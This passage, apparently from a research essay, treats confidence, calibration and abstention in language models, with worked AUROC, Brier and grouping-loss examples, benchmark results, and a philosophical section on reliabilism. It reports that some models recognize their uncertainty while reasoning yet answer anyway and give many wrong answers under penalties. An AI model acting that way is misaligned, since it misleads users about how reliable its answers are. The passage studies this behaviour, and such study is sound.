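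Overall AUROC can also be lower than the AUROC within every subject. Suppose a model gets half its answers right in each of three subjects. It assigns 1.00 to right answers and 0.99 to wrong ones in the first subject, 0.60 and 0.59 in the second, and 0.20 and 0.19 in the third. Its AUROC is 1 within each subject but only 0.67 overall, because in half of the comparisons between subjects the wrong answer gets the higher score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates such cases to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined, and avoids using overall AUROC as a main result for this reason.

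In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) looked for such reversals in 11,019 answers from the open model Stable LM 2 12B to four sets of questions. They compared 35 confidence measures in pairs. In 66 of the 595 pairs, one measure had the higher AUROC in all four sets but would have had the lower one in some mixture of them. The reversals disappeared when they put each measure's scores on a common scale across the sets. Averaging the within-topic AUROCs also avoids reversals, but it suits only people who compare answers within a topic. Someone who uses a single cutoff for all topics also needs scores that rank answers correctly across topics.

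### Discrimination within a subject

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides data on how much of the discrimination that researchers report comes from recognizing the topic. In the study, 33 models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer.

| Subject group | Average AUROC |
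|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
| Humanities | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

These six figures average 0.69, and the models' AUROCs on all the questions together average about 0.70. Recognizing the subject group therefore seems to have added almost nothing to the AUROC. This makes sense because average accuracy was similar in every group, between 83% and 92%, whereas B's two subjects are 40 percentage points apart. But each group combines several MMLU subjects, and a model could still raise its AUROC by recognizing which of those are easy.

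An overall AUROC can also hide a subject in which a model's confidence doesn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science. This result comes from a partial run of 981 questions, and Cacioli warns against relying on the pattern for any one model. When he split the questions in half at random, a model's pattern across the six subjects typically had a correlation of only 0.16 between the two halves.

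Even within a subject, a model might only be recognizing which questions are hard. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested this with four models on nine benchmarks. For each question, it measured difficulty by how many of the other three models succeeded, then compared only answers to questions with the same score. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74. This is good evidence that discrimination involves more than recognizing questions that are hard for every model, although a four-level scale leaves some differences in difficulty uncontrolled.

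*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used perceptual tasks, whose difficulty is easier to control. On a task about differences in contrast, stimulus strength alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.952, and adding the model's confidence raised this to 0.970. On a task about shapes, adding confidence raised the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.922. Among stimuli of the same strength, a one-unit rise in confidence multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.02 on the contrast task and 1.23 on the shape task. Confidence therefore added some information, but difficulty accounted for most of what could be predicted.

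Discrimination can also vanish when all the questions are hard. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.781 for a model on two sets of medical questions, where it answered 81% and 72% correctly. On MedXpertQA, a harder medical set, it answered 15% correctly and its AUROC was 0.506.

Lucky guesses explain part of this fall. Random guessing would get 10% of the MedXpertQA questions right, so a model that could solve about one question in 20 and guessed the rest would score about 15%. Even if its confidence were always higher on the questions it could solve, its AUROC would be only about 0.68. But luck cannot explain DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result. It got 41% right with an AUROC of 0.408, so its confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong.

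### Grouping loss and irreducible loss

To say exactly what a predictor like B misses, we need a probability for each question. Let $p$ be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, meaning the share of its answers that would be right if it answered the question many times. Sampling can produce different answers to the same question, so $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1.

Take a group of questions to which the predictor gives the same confidence, now written $c_k$ to keep it separate from $p$. The group's expected success rate $s_k$ is the average of $p$ over its questions. The refinement of the group, $s_k(1-s_k)$, has two parts:

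$$s_k(1-s_k) = \left(\overline{p^2} - s_k^2\right) + \left(s_k - \overline{p^2}\right)$$

Here $\overline{p^2}$ is the average of $p^2$ in the group. The first part is the variance of $p$ among the group's questions, and the second is the average of $p(1-p)$. The expected Brier score therefore has three terms:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-s_k)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}_k(p)}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

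Meelis Kull and Peter Flach published this kind of decomposition in 2015. In *Beyond calibration: estimating the grouping loss of modern neural networks* (2023), Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux developed a way to estimate the grouping loss.

Calibration loss is the calibration term from Murphy's decomposition. Grouping loss is the loss from giving the same confidence to questions with different chances of success. Irreducible loss would remain even if the predictor's confidence equaled $p$ on every question. Comparing these terms with Murphy's shows that the total variance of $p$ across questions is the sum of resolution, which is the part the predictor's confidence reflects, and grouping loss, which is the rest.

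Now imagine two worlds in which a predictor assigns 0.7 to each of 100 questions.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, $p$ | 0.7 for every question | 1 for 70 questions, 0 for 30 |
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0 | 0.21 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.21 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In World 1, no predictor given only the question can do better than the constant prediction. In World 2, a better predictor could identify all 30 failures in advance, while the constant prediction identifies none of them. The constant prediction has the same calibration, Brier score and AUROC in both worlds.

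Asking every question twice would tell the two worlds apart. Two independent answers to the same question differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the observed disagreement rate estimates the irreducible loss. The disagreement rate would be about 42% in World 1 and zero in World 2. Cacioli retested one model, GLM-5, after three months, and its two answers were both right or both wrong on 98.5% of 598 questions. This gives an irreducible loss of about 0.0075, so chance played little part in which questions the model got right.

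B's within-topic AUROC of 0.5 could therefore have two explanations. One is that $p$ is 0.9 for every geography question and 0.5 for every chemistry question, in which case no predictor that sees only the question can do better than B. The other is that the model always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong. B's 0.17 of refinement would then be all grouping loss, and a predictor with per-case discrimination could remove it.

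What is irreducible depends on the predictor's input. Even in World 1, a predictor that reads the answer may detect a mistake in it, as Claude may have done in Kale's mathematics test.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, separated what a model's confidence shows about the question from what it shows about the answer. They sampled many responses per question from five open models, using two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. One of their confidence measures was the gap in log probability between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the response. Because $p$ is the same for every response to a question, only differences between the responses can provide discrimination among them.

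| Model | AUROC, same question | AUROC, different questions | AUROC, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

The overall AUROC is almost identical to the AUROC for pairs of answers to different questions, because these make up about 99% of all pairs. Gemma 4 26B therefore has a respectable overall AUROC of 0.763 despite having no ability to tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues also found that information about the question's difficulty appears early in a response, while the weaker information about the answer is more concentrated near the end.

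Many of the easy comparisons involve questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. When Zhou and colleagues left these out, the average AUROC for answers to the same question was 0.615, and a similar measure of how well confidence ranked questions by success rate was 0.666. The difference was no longer statistically significant. Confidence was a good indicator of whether a question was far beyond or well within the model's ability, but it was not much better for ranking the questions in between than for ranking answers to the same question.

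### Estimating what confidence misses

Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 0.6 probability of having cancer. Half of them might belong to a subgroup in which everyone has cancer, and the other half to one in which only 20% do. Most prediction problems don't allow repeated trials, so no one can observe each person's probability. But the cancer rates of the two subgroups can be measured, and their variance is 0.16. Splitting the cases that share a confidence value gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because any differences within the subgroups would add to that loss.

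Putting answers with confidence from 0.5 to 1 into one bin would inflate this estimate by including differences that the original confidence scores did capture. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimate the extra variance and subtract it.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. A model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer and gets 20% of them wrong, always because it confuses minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, but anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every failure. If the model had assigned 0.9 instead, lowering this to 0.8 would have reduced its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. Rescaling could not reduce the remaining 0.16, because all of it is grouping loss.

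Dey and colleagues looked for missed information of this kind in four small models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. They trained predictors on the models' activations and the probabilities of the answer options. They then replaced each predictor with an approximation that used only the original confidence and preserved its ranking. The Brier score worsened by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models, so the original confidence lacked some useful information. On a set of science questions, the score clearly worsened for only one of the four. Using activations clearly improved on using the full output probabilities alone in only two of the eight combinations of model and test, which suggests that some of the missing information was already in the models' outputs.

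### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall because its overconfidence about some groups of questions cancels out its underconfidence about others. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues published an early study of this problem, *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024). They asked Mistral 7B for people's birth dates and measured its confidence by the consistency of its repeated answers. Confidence was close to the success rate overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very inaccurate for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

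Ordinary recalibration applies the same correction to every question. When Mistral named the composers of songs and stated its confidence, ordinary recalibration reduced the Brier score from 1.28 to 0.34 on Brier's doubled scale, but the estimated grouping loss only from 0.096 to 0.091. Chen and colleagues then used the model's internal representation of the questions to sort them into eight groups and recalibrated each group separately, which reduced the Brier score to 0.27 and the estimated grouping loss to 0.009. Ordinary recalibration can even increase grouping loss if it gives the same confidence to answers that previously had different confidences. When confidence was measured by consistency, it raised Mistral's grouping loss on the composer questions from 0.0095 to 0.0114.

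A more recent audit found a larger gap between overall and subgroup calibration. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested Laya, a small model that chooses among options supplied by the user, on 1,000 Portuguese requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant. After temperature scaling, Laya's expected calibration error was 0.045 overall but 0.312 for requests about dates and times, with a median of 0.142 across request types.

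Brom points out that part of this gap comes from ECE's upward bias in small samples. Some of these groups may have had as few as 30 requests. If 30 perfectly calibrated answers were spread evenly over the 15 bins he used, their ECE would average about 0.23. Real confidence values cluster in fewer bins, which reduces the bias, but 0.312 is probably still an overestimate.

Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. In the version Brom gives, for every group $G$ on the list and every bin of confidence that contains enough answers:

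$$\left|\,\text{average of } (y - c) \text{ among answers in } G \text{ in that bin}\,\right| \le \kappa$$

Here $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), $c$ is the confidence, and $\kappa$ is a small tolerance. A question in Portuguese about a drug dose might belong to the groups "medicine", "Portuguese" and "answers that contain a number", and confidence would have to be calibrated in all three.

One way to calibrate confidence within every group is to correct the errors one at a time. If the confidence in some group and bin is too high or too low by $d$ on average, shifting it by $d$ to correct the error lowers the Brier score by $d^2$ times the share of answers affected. A shift may create an error in an overlapping group, but the overall Brier score still falls each time. Since the score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually end.

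Multicalibration requires some discrimination if the groups have different success rates. A constant prediction of 0.7 is calibrated over B's 100 answers but not within geography, where the model is right 90% of the time. However, B is calibrated within both subjects, so multicalibration by subject does not require it to separate right answers from wrong ones in chemistry.

Calibration on every listed group does not guarantee calibration on groups that are not on the list. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of geography questions in English and 50% in Portuguese, but 50% of chemistry questions in English and 90% in Portuguese. If there are equal numbers of all four kinds of question, a constant confidence of 0.7 is calibrated for each subject and each language, but it is off by 0.2 for every combination of the two.

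### The reference class problem

One remedy is to add smaller groups to the list. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that if every case had its own group, a multicalibrated predictor would have to assign each case its true probability, so it would have no grouping loss. But with only one answer per question, each group's success rate is either 0 or 1, so no one can check whether a prediction of 0.7 was right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues say that guarantees for individual cases are impossible in general, and they describe multicalibration as a compromise between such guarantees and overall calibration.

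Philosophers call a related difficulty the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, and each may give it a different probability. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions about European capitals and 80% of questions about Portugal. The question "What is the capital of Portugal?" belongs to both classes, and both rates are correct. A traditional recommendation is to use the narrowest class with enough data, but neither class contains the other, and this question is the only one in both. Reliabilists face a similar problem in saying which process formed a credence.

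Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, whereas a forecaster cannot rerun a day's weather. The chance $p$ is the model's success rate over these repeated answers. This rate still depends on choices such as the wording of the question, the instructions before it and the randomness in how the software draws each token. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia has a 70% chance of writing "Canberra" when the software draws tokens at random. If the software always takes the most probable token instead, the same model will write "Canberra" practically every time. A prediction of 0.7 is then exactly right under the first setting but too low under the second, where $p$ is about 1.

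## What each property contributes to deciding when to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 2, and abstaining, for example by writing "I don't know", earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average. This is positive only when $p$ is above 2/3, so a model should answer if its chance of being right is more than two thirds and abstain if it is less. For any penalty $L$:

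$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is 0 if there is no penalty for a wrong answer, 0.5 if the penalty is 1 point and 0.9 if it is 9 points. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

Predictors A, B and C each rated the same 100 answers, of which 70 were right. With a penalty of 2, the rule gives these results:

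| Predictor | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Score | Score with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.7 on every answer | 100 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| B: 0.9 on half, 0.5 on half | 50 | 45 | 5 | 35 | 35 |
| C: 1.00 if right, 0.99 if wrong | 100 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

A's confidence is always just above the 2/3 threshold, so the model answers everything. B's 0.5 is below the threshold, so the model gives only the confident half of its answers. C discriminates perfectly, but its 0.99 is also above the threshold, so the model still answers everything and earns no more than with A. A user who knew C's record could raise the threshold to 0.995 and earn 70 points.

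Discrimination therefore determines how much a model can gain by abstaining, and calibration lets someone achieve that gain by applying the rule unchanged. Rescaling C's confidence would only change which cut-off yields the 70 points.

When the penalty is fixed and known, each confidence only has to be on the correct side of the threshold. If B assigned 0.99 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.5, it would be poorly calibrated but would still score 35. Calibration at every level matters when the penalty varies, or when the person choosing the confidence values doesn't know the penalty.

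The penalty also affects which of two calibrated predictors is more useful. Predictor D was certain about 20 of its 100 answers and gave the rest 0.5, while E gave 0.7 to half of its answers and 0.3 to the other half. With a penalty of 1, E earns 20 points and D earns 10. With a penalty of 2, E earns 5 and D still earns 10.

### The Brier score as an average over penalties

An equivalent way to set the stakes is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining, where $t = L/(1+L)$. It is then best to answer when the chance of being right is above $t$. Suppose a model follows this rule with confidence $c$ in an answer whose outcome is $y$ (1 or 0), and every value of $t$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It answers when $t$ is below $c$, so its average score is:

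$$\int_0^c y\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = cy + \frac{1-c^2}{2} = \frac{1 + y - (c-y)^2}{2}$$

Over many questions, this averages $(1 + b - B)/2$, where $b$ is the base rate and $B$ is the Brier score. A, B and C would earn about 0.745, 0.765 and 0.703 per question. The Brier score therefore measures how useful a set of confidences would be to someone who might face any of these stakes. The reward that Damani and colleagues used in training, $y - (q-y)^2$, is the same quantity apart from a constant and a factor of 2.

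### Applying the rule to real confidence

Moon tested the rule on 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions. The models answered every question, and a program then kept an answer only if its P(True), recalibrated on other questions from the same set, was above the threshold. The last two columns below show the average gain per question, compared with always abstaining, for this program and for a perfect selector that keeps only the right answers.

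| Reward for abstaining | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers | Gain | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At a threshold of 0.5, using the models' confidence to decide when to answer achieved about two fifths of the possible gain. At 0.75, it achieved a tenth, because few groups of answers were reliable enough to be worth giving.

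Calibration determined whether the program did better than it would have by never answering, which would have earned 0.75 at the 0.75 threshold. With the original P(True) values, it scored 0.650, clearly worse. Recalibrating the values raised the score to 0.762. But the correction did not always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the program answered 29% of them at this threshold and again did worse than never answering.

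### Accuracy-coverage curves

An accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate a model would be on the questions it answers at each possible confidence cut-off. To draw it, researchers rank the answers from most to least confident. They then plot the accuracy of the top-ranked answers against the share of questions those answers make up, called the coverage. Some papers plot the error rate instead, so lower curves are better.

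A's curve is flat at 70% because A gives every answer the same confidence, so selecting answers by confidence is no better than selecting at random. B's curve stays at 90% up to half coverage, then falls gradually. C's curve stays at 100% until all 70 right answers are included, then falls. At full coverage, all three curves are at the base rate of 70%.

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) uses "selective gain" for the improvement over the base rate at a given coverage. B's selective gain at half coverage is 20 percentage points. Researchers also report the area under the whole curve, which is about 0.70 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.95 for C. *Operadic consistency* (2026) notes that a random order gives an area equal to the model's accuracy, so a model can have a larger area than another because it is more accurate, even if its confidence discriminates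 less well.

If the accuracy at some coverage is $a$, the average score per question with penalty $L$ is:

$$\text{score} = \text{coverage} \times \big(a - L(1-a)\big)$$

At half coverage and a penalty of 2, B scores 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35 per question, or 35 points per 100 questions. Like AUROC, the curve doesn't measure calibration. It can show that answering half the questions is best, but not which stated confidence to use as the cutoff for answering half of a new set.

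### Answering only the more confident half

Cacioli measured these gains in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, at seven sampling temperatures, for 224,000 trials in all. Their confidence was the average log probability of the tokens in each answer. These are results from the July 2026 version of the paper for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

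| Model | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, more confident half | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2 | 62.7% | 80.1% | 0.760 |

Llama-3-Instruct was more accurate than Gemma-2 when both gave only half their answers, although Gemma-2 was more accurate overall. With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer, withholding some answers would take Llama-3-Base from losing 57 points per 100 questions to earning 11, and Gemma-2 from losing 12 to earning 20. Gemma-2's confidence is less informative, but it still scores higher because it answers more questions correctly.

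The four models ranked in the same order by accuracy gain as by the information measure, which is the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy matter less here because each model is compared with itself. But a less accurate model has more room to improve. Gemma-2 achieved 47% of its maximum possible gain of 37 points, and Llama-3-Base achieved 55% of its maximum of 48. Llama-3-Instruct achieved 59%, so it would rank first by share of possible gain.

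In earlier versions of the paper, Mistral, the fourth model, was the least accurate but had the most informative confidence, and the ranking of the models by accuracy was exactly the reverse of their ranking by information. The program that marked the answers largely caused this result. It compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and often missed a right answer inside a longer sentence. People checked 1,200 of its decisions and found that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's.

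Cacioli changed the program to mark an answer correct if it contained an accepted answer. Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 56.0%, its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, and its rank on the information measure fell from first to third. The reversed ranking became weaker on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. One sentence in the corrected paper still describes Mistral as the model that benefits most from abstaining, which contradicts the new results.

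The correction is incomplete. In a further check, 18% of the answers the new program rejected were right, and this rate still differed between models, so small differences in the rankings are unreliable. Uneven marking is especially risky in studies of confidence because it can change both a model's apparent accuracy and its apparent discrimination. For example, if wordy answers tend to have lower token probabilities, marking correct ones wrong will make low confidence look like a better sign of error than it is.

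### Frontier models under a penalty

Most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining, so the best strategy is to answer everything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Accuracy alone would favor o4-mini, even though it made far more errors.

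GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right when the prompt told it never to abstain. When it could abstain, it gave about 6 fewer right answers and 56 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is good evidence of discrimination, but the model still answered too often for most purposes. Fewer than half of the answers it did give were right, so even with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

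Kalai and colleagues then told four larger models the reward for abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the reward rose. With a penalty of 1, they scored 0.46, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.14 per question, respectively. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero.

The models scored higher when they answered each question twice and abstained if they judged that the two answers disagreed. With a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose to 0.55 and GPT-5's to 0.30. Comparing the answers must therefore have provided information about correctness that the models had not used when deciding whether to answer.

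*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models responded much less to penalties. It tested 11 frontier models on grade-school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of 1 to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, although a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The results may differ because SimpleQA's obscure questions give models clearer signs that they don't know the answer.

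More recent models do much better when the penalty is 1. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a wrong guess scores worse than an abstention. In the first round, in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

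The leading models reach their scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and gave no full answer to the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right, which, together with its score, implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 2, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 would grow from 8 points to about 25, but with no penalty Fable 5.1 would be ahead.

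These figures do not show which model discriminates better, because they give only one point on each model's accuracy-coverage curve. Gemini's accuracy was about 93% at 63% coverage, and Fable's was about 76% at 90%. Fable might do as well as Gemini if it declined more questions. The share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, does not show which model discriminates better either, because a model could reduce it to zero by never answering.

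Training a model with a penalty for wrong answers can have more effect than stating the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but right answers also fell, from about 89% to 63%. The model lost about three right answers for each error it avoided. With a penalty of 10, this still improves the score by about 60 points per 100 questions, but a model with perfect discrimination could have avoided the errors without losing any right answers.

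### Self-knowledge or useful behavior

Abstaining can raise a model's score even when the decision to abstain uses no information about individual answers. If B's two groups are geography and chemistry, declining every chemistry question raises the score from 10 to 35. Declining every question earns 0, which is more than the four models in Kalai and colleagues' test earned with a penalty of 3.

Models may also abstain for reasons unrelated to their confidence. Moon added a line to the prompt telling the small open models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". At a stated threshold of 0.75, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The abstention rate alone would have made these models seem cautious, when they were mostly responding to the wording.

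The evidence that confidence affects abstention is better in larger models. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then gave it the same questions with an option to abstain. Its token probabilities in the first round predicted its abstentions far better than the difficulty of the questions did. They also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations by adding the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. The model abstained on between 7% and 66.5% of questions, depending on the direction and strength of the change.

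This intervention is good evidence that some internal state controls abstention, but that state may not be purely confidence in the answer. Kumaran and colleagues selected the cases by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of the abstain option, so the difference they added may partly represent a tendency to choose that option.

The abstentions were also not very accurate. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions, its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. Assuming the normal distributions of signal detection theory, using those probabilities to choose the same share of questions to answer would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because it warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did.

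Moon tested more directly whether a model had learned about itself. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain when its own recalibrated P(True) was low, then compared it with a copy trained on another model's record. The first version was no better than the copy at choosing which questions to answer, so Moon concluded that it had learned "a difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge". In a smaller test with Qwen2.5 7B, training on the model's own record led to slightly better choices. This training can therefore teach a model something specific to itself, but successful abstention alone doesn't show that it has.

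Models should decline some questions whatever they know. When a mathematics problem lacks a necessary number, for example, a model has to notice a flaw in the problem rather than a gap in its own knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested frontier models on 20 sets of questions, including mathematics problems with missing information. The models were nearly perfect at declining on some sets and almost never succeeded on others. Training for reasoning made them worse at declining even as their accuracy improved.

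Failure to abstain is also weak evidence against self-knowledge. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized their uncertainty while reasoning and then answered anyway. In Moon's experiment, asking the trained OLMo model to reply in a few words raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to more than 93%, although the request gave it no information about whether its answers were right. A model may therefore answer despite being uncertain because the prompt seems to call for an answer.

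## Whether a calibrated process is a reliable one

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who looks out of the window and concludes that it is raining has a justified belief, because careful looking usually leads to the truth. Someone who believes through wishful thinking that she will soon be a millionaire does not, even if she turns out to be right. A person doesn't need to know how reliable the process is for her belief to be justified. Alvin Goldman published the best-known version of this theory in 1979.

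Reliabilism does not carry over easily to credences. The belief that the streets are wet is true or false, but a credence of 0.7 that they are wet is neither, so a process that produces only credences has no share of true outputs to measure. Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* shows that it would be too lenient to count a credence as a success whenever its proposition is true. Suppose we know that it rains on 90% of days in our city, but each day for a month we have a credence of only 0.51 that it will rain, and by chance it rains every day. All of these credences would count as successes, although each was much too low.

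Another way is to compare each credence with the objective probability of the proposition. Tang objects with the case of Jack, who is known to assert truths 60% of the time. A listener with no other information seems justified in giving each of his statements a credence of 0.6. But if the statements concern matters that are already settled, their objective probabilities are all 1 or 0, and none of the listener's credences match. Correctness predictions have the same problem. Once a model has answered "Canberra", the answer is either right or wrong, so a prediction of 0.7 could never match the objective probability.

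### Ramsey's habits and Goldman's objection

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested a better comparison in 1926, half a century before Goldman's theory. He thought that people form opinions by habit and that we should judge an opinion by the habit behind it. A habit deserves praise if the degree of belief it produces is near "the actual proportion in which the habit leads to truth". In one of his examples, a person who sees a yellow toadstool always believes to some degree that it is unwholesome. The best degree is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. Likewise, he thought that how much to trust a certain feeling of remembering depends on how often events remembered with that feeling really happened.

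Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, interprets Ramsey's account as an early version of the view that reasonable credences come from calibrated processes. He also points out that Ramsey required credences to match the actual frequencies, whether or not anyone knows them. If 80% of yellow toadstools are unwholesome, a credence of 0.8 that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is reasonable even if nobody has counted them.

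Goldman considered a calibration theory of this kind in 1986 and rejected it. Suppose that 70% of the propositions a person has an opinion about are true. She could be perfectly calibrated by giving each one a credence of 0.7, whether it concerned her own name or the winner of next year's election. Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call these credences perfectly reliable. The same objection applies to Predictor A, which always gives 0.7.

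### Why Dunn rejects the Brier score

Dunn argues that calibration is the right measure of reliability and that it would be a mistake to use the Brier score instead. Using the Brier score is an obvious response to Goldman because it would penalize those uniform credences for their lack of resolution.

One of Dunn's objections to using the Brier score as a measure of reliability is that it favors processes that produce extreme credences. When 90% of the propositions are true, the best constant credence is 0.9, which gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. When 60% are true, the best constant credence is 0.6, which scores 0.24. By this measure, a process that always gives 0.6 could never be as reliable as one that always gives 0.9 is at its best. Dunn finds this odd because a process that produces only cautious full beliefs, such as "it will be cloudy or above 70 degrees", can be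 just as reliable as one that produces the bolder belief "it will be cloudy", though it is less informative.

His other reason comes from three ways of judging whether there is a bird in a tree. A birdwatcher who sees a blue patch has a credence of 0.95 that it is a blue jay, and 95% of such patches are blue jays. On seeing a red patch, she has a credence of 0.7 that it is a cardinal. Berries and other things are also red, and only 70% of red patches are cardinals. A third process responds to the same blue patches as the first but produces a credence of only 0.6. Splitting the Brier score into its two parts shows where each process does well or badly:

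| Process | Credence | Share true | Calibration term | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Cardinal | 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Blue jay, misjudged | 0.6 | 95% | 0.1225 | 0.0475 | 0.17 |

By the Brier score, the misjudged blue jay process is more reliable than the cardinal process. A reliabilist who used this score would have to say the blue jay process's credences are also better justified. Dunn thinks this is absurd. For someone who sees a red patch, no credence would be better than 0.7, whereas someone who sees a blue patch could do much better than 0.6. The misjudged process scores better only because blue patches are a better guide to birds than red patches are.

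A defender of the Brier score could reply that some situations allow no justified credences. Reliabilists already say this about full beliefs. Dunn answers that credences differ from full beliefs because someone with weak evidence can lower her credence until it fits the evidence.

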